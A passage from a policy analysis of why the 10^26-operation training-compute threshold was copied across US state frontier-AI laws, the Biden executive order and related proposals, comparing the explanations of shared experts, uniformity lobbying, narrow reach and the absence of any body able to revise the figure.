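CSIS attributes the similarity of frontier AI rules to "coevolution", meaning that many of the same experts, companies and advocacy groups worked on several of them at about the same time. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a group on technical risk for the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California report and is vice-chair of the code's group on transparency. State lawmakers also coordinated their bills, and some of the advocacy groups shared philanthropic funders.

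The sponsors followed each other's work. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, the RAISE Act's sponsors praised the law and said their own bill did the same basic thing (Gounardes and Bores, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*).

If shared personnel determined the number, texts written by overlapping groups should have the same one. The EU's threshold differs, at 10^25, but it is a poor test because the EU enacted the AI Act in June 2024, before Bengio began work on the code, and the code's drafters could not change the Act's threshold. The EU case is more informative about the influence of precedent. According to CSIS, the EU's negotiators used Biden's figure as a benchmark but settled on a lower one.

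The California report is a better test of the experts' influence. Bommasani and his co-authors could have endorsed 10^26, but they were unenthusiastic about compute thresholds and mainly wanted lawmakers to be able to change them. CSIS uses coevolution chiefly to explain why different laws impose similar duties, such as publishing a safety framework, and finds much less agreement on which models the laws should cover.

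Shared experts therefore do little to explain the number. Having the same sponsor explains more, at least in California, where Wiener could reuse a definition the legislature had already passed.

### The wish for uniform rules

New York provides the best evidence that companies and officials wanted uniform rules. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), technology lobbyists won changes to the RAISE Act by arguing that state bills should match. City & State (2025) reports that Hochul at first treated her near-copy of SB 53 as a best offer, which led to an apparent stalemate with legislators. When she signed the bill, she presented the two states' laws as a common benchmark absent federal action. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls New York's rapid alignment an example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states adopt California's rules.

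States that want uniform laws should drop the tests that only they use and keep the ones they share. New York's legislators did this when they removed their cost and distillation tests and kept the 10^26-operations threshold. Illinois then adopted the same threshold and revenue test.

Michigan's bill is the exception because it measures spending instead of operations. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, written before New York changed its law, cited Michigan and New York as examples of a growing patchwork and recommended keeping state definitions aligned. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on later bills and that Michigan's may eventually follow it. If Michigan enacts its spending test unchanged, that will count against this explanation.

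Companies seem to have cared more about having one set of rules than about the number itself. In June 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to adopt the states' common requirements and then preempt state law, an approach it called "reverse federalism". In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed critique of OpenAI's proposal, Khan (2026) points out that the proposal leaves the threshold undefined. Khan argues that without a threshold, and without knowing who would pay for compliance, nobody can tell whether the plan would protect start-ups or entrench the leading companies. OpenAI's request still helped keep the 10^26 threshold in use, because any bill based on the three state laws would start with that number.

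The wish for uniformity explains why the threshold spread between states, but not why it was 10^26. If California had enacted 3 × 10^26, the same lobbying would probably have brought that figure to New York. Uniformity also doesn't explain why New York's bill already contained 10^26 in March 2025, when no state had enacted a threshold for it to match.

### Few companies to object

In 2024, only a handful of organisations could have reached the threshold, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis.

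The bill's supporters advertised this narrow scope. Transformer's *Wiener* quotes Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, as saying the definition targeted "a very narrow group of developers". In a letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, published as Safe Secure AI's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener wrote that the bill excluded the vast majority of developers. But he based this claim on the $100 million cost condition and did not mention 10^26.

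The 10^26 threshold affects few companies, but two bills that used it still failed. The California Chamber of Commerce attacked the threshold in SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed the bill partly because it covered only the largest models. The White House opposed Utah's bill even though it applied only to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue. SB 53, which had the same compute threshold as SB 1047 but much lighter duties, became law.

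The threshold's narrow reach helps explain why it survived negotiations over other parts of the bills. California legislators added a revenue test to SB 53 to protect start-ups and later raised the revenue figure, but they never changed the 10^26 threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* describes the increase as one of several concessions to opponents. Raising the revenue figure was a more direct way to protect smaller companies, because a higher compute threshold would also have excluded some large companies' models.

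A lower threshold would probably have met more resistance. David Sacks, for example, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10^25. The EU did adopt 10^25, but it also gave developers a way to contest their classification.

If the threshold has survived because it affects few companies, pressure to raise it should grow as more models cross it. The FRONTIER Act already provides for this by letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

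### Nobody with both the power and the duty to change it

Weil and colleagues call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". They expect any fixed compute threshold to become outdated by default and cover too many models, too few, or the wrong ones.

In April 2025 they warned that California's legislators would probably leave an updating procedure out of future AI bills unless somebody championed it. They gave three likely objections: companies dislike sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend a law beyond its purpose, and agencies may lack the necessary expertise. They proposed reviews at fixed intervals, a competent agency with enough staff and data, and a clause limiting the agency's powers. The clause might, for example, let updates cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase a particular risk.

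They were wrong to say that SB 1047 lacked an updating procedure, but their prediction about later bills was correct. Five months after their warning, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to revise the definition in SB 53.

| Text | Who would review the threshold | Power to change it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Secretary of Commerce | Yes | Revoked before Commerce set another number |
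| SB 1047 | Government Operations Agency | Yes, with a board's approval | Vetoed |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney General | Yes | Legislators removed the power |
| SB 53 as enacted | Department of Technology | No, advice only | First report due by 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act as amended | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No, advice only | First report due on 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | Upwards only | Not enacted |

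Officials with the power to change a compute threshold have not yet done so, which is some evidence against the idea that 10^26 survived because nobody could revise it. Commerce had both the power and the duty to do so for nearly fifteen months, but its proposed reporting rule kept 10^26. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold by delegated act (a form of regulation), according to the Center for Data Innovation, but the figure is still 10^25.

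SB 53, the oldest of the state laws, has been in force for less than a year, so the lack of an agency with the power to change the threshold has had little time to matter. More importantly, it cannot explain why legislators copied the figure in the first place, since every legislature that adopted 10^26 was free to choose another number.

If evidence accumulates that 10^26 operations is too high or too low, the state agencies can only advise legislators to change the threshold. In California, that advice is due every year with no end date, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

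An agency with the power to change the number might not update it quickly either. Khan notes that a federal agency must normally publish a proposed change to a binding rule, take comments and give reasons. This slows revision, but it also lets companies plan ahead and makes it harder for them to influence the agency in private.

The figure therefore lasted for different reasons at different stages. Legislators copied the federal number into SB 1047, then copied it from SB 1047 into the first New York bill and probably into SB 53. Since California enacted SB 53, the wish for uniform rules has been the strongest explanation. Throughout, the number was easier to keep because it affected few companies, so few had a reason to fight over it.

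### Whether only the number survived

It is possible to argue that the order's policy ended in January 2025 and that only its number survived. The legal consequences of crossing 10^26 have changed considerably:

| Text | Duties from crossing 10^26 alone | Further duties if the developer or model also meets a financial test |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Reports to Commerce on training, security and test results | No financial test |
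| Final SB 1047 | None | Safety plan, shutdown capability and annual audits |
| SB 53 | Basic transparency reports and incident reports | Published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| Illinois SB 315 | Basic transparency reports and incident reports | Published safety framework and, from 2028, annual independent audits |

The order did not require developers to tell the public anything, while SB 53's transparency reports and safety frameworks are public. However, the government has lost advance notice. The order covered training runs that companies were still planning, but under SB 53 a developer can wait until it releases a model to publish the transparency report. Large developers also send the state summaries of risks from their internal use of models, but these only partly make up for the lost notice.

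The threshold also now covers a different group of models. In 2024 it applied mainly to the next generation, but by 2026 the largest known models used well over 10^26 operations. It was intended to give early warning, but now applies mostly to models that companies are already selling.

Still, the order's basic approach, using a large amount of training compute as the reason to demand information from a developer, survived along with the number. Large developers' frameworks under SB 53 also cover subjects similar to those of the order's reports, such as the security of model weights. In his letter to Lofgren, Wiener said that SB 1047 addressed the same types of risk as Biden's order, including new pathogens and major cyberattacks. SB 53 also covers biological weapons and cyberattacks.

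Among developers that have crossed 10^26 operations, the revenue test now decides which have the heaviest duties. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue has no duties under the state definition if its largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, but it has all the duties if that model took 1.1 × 10^26. For a company with $100 million in revenue, the same increase brings only the basic duties. The compute threshold therefore makes the most difference to companies that already meet the revenue test.
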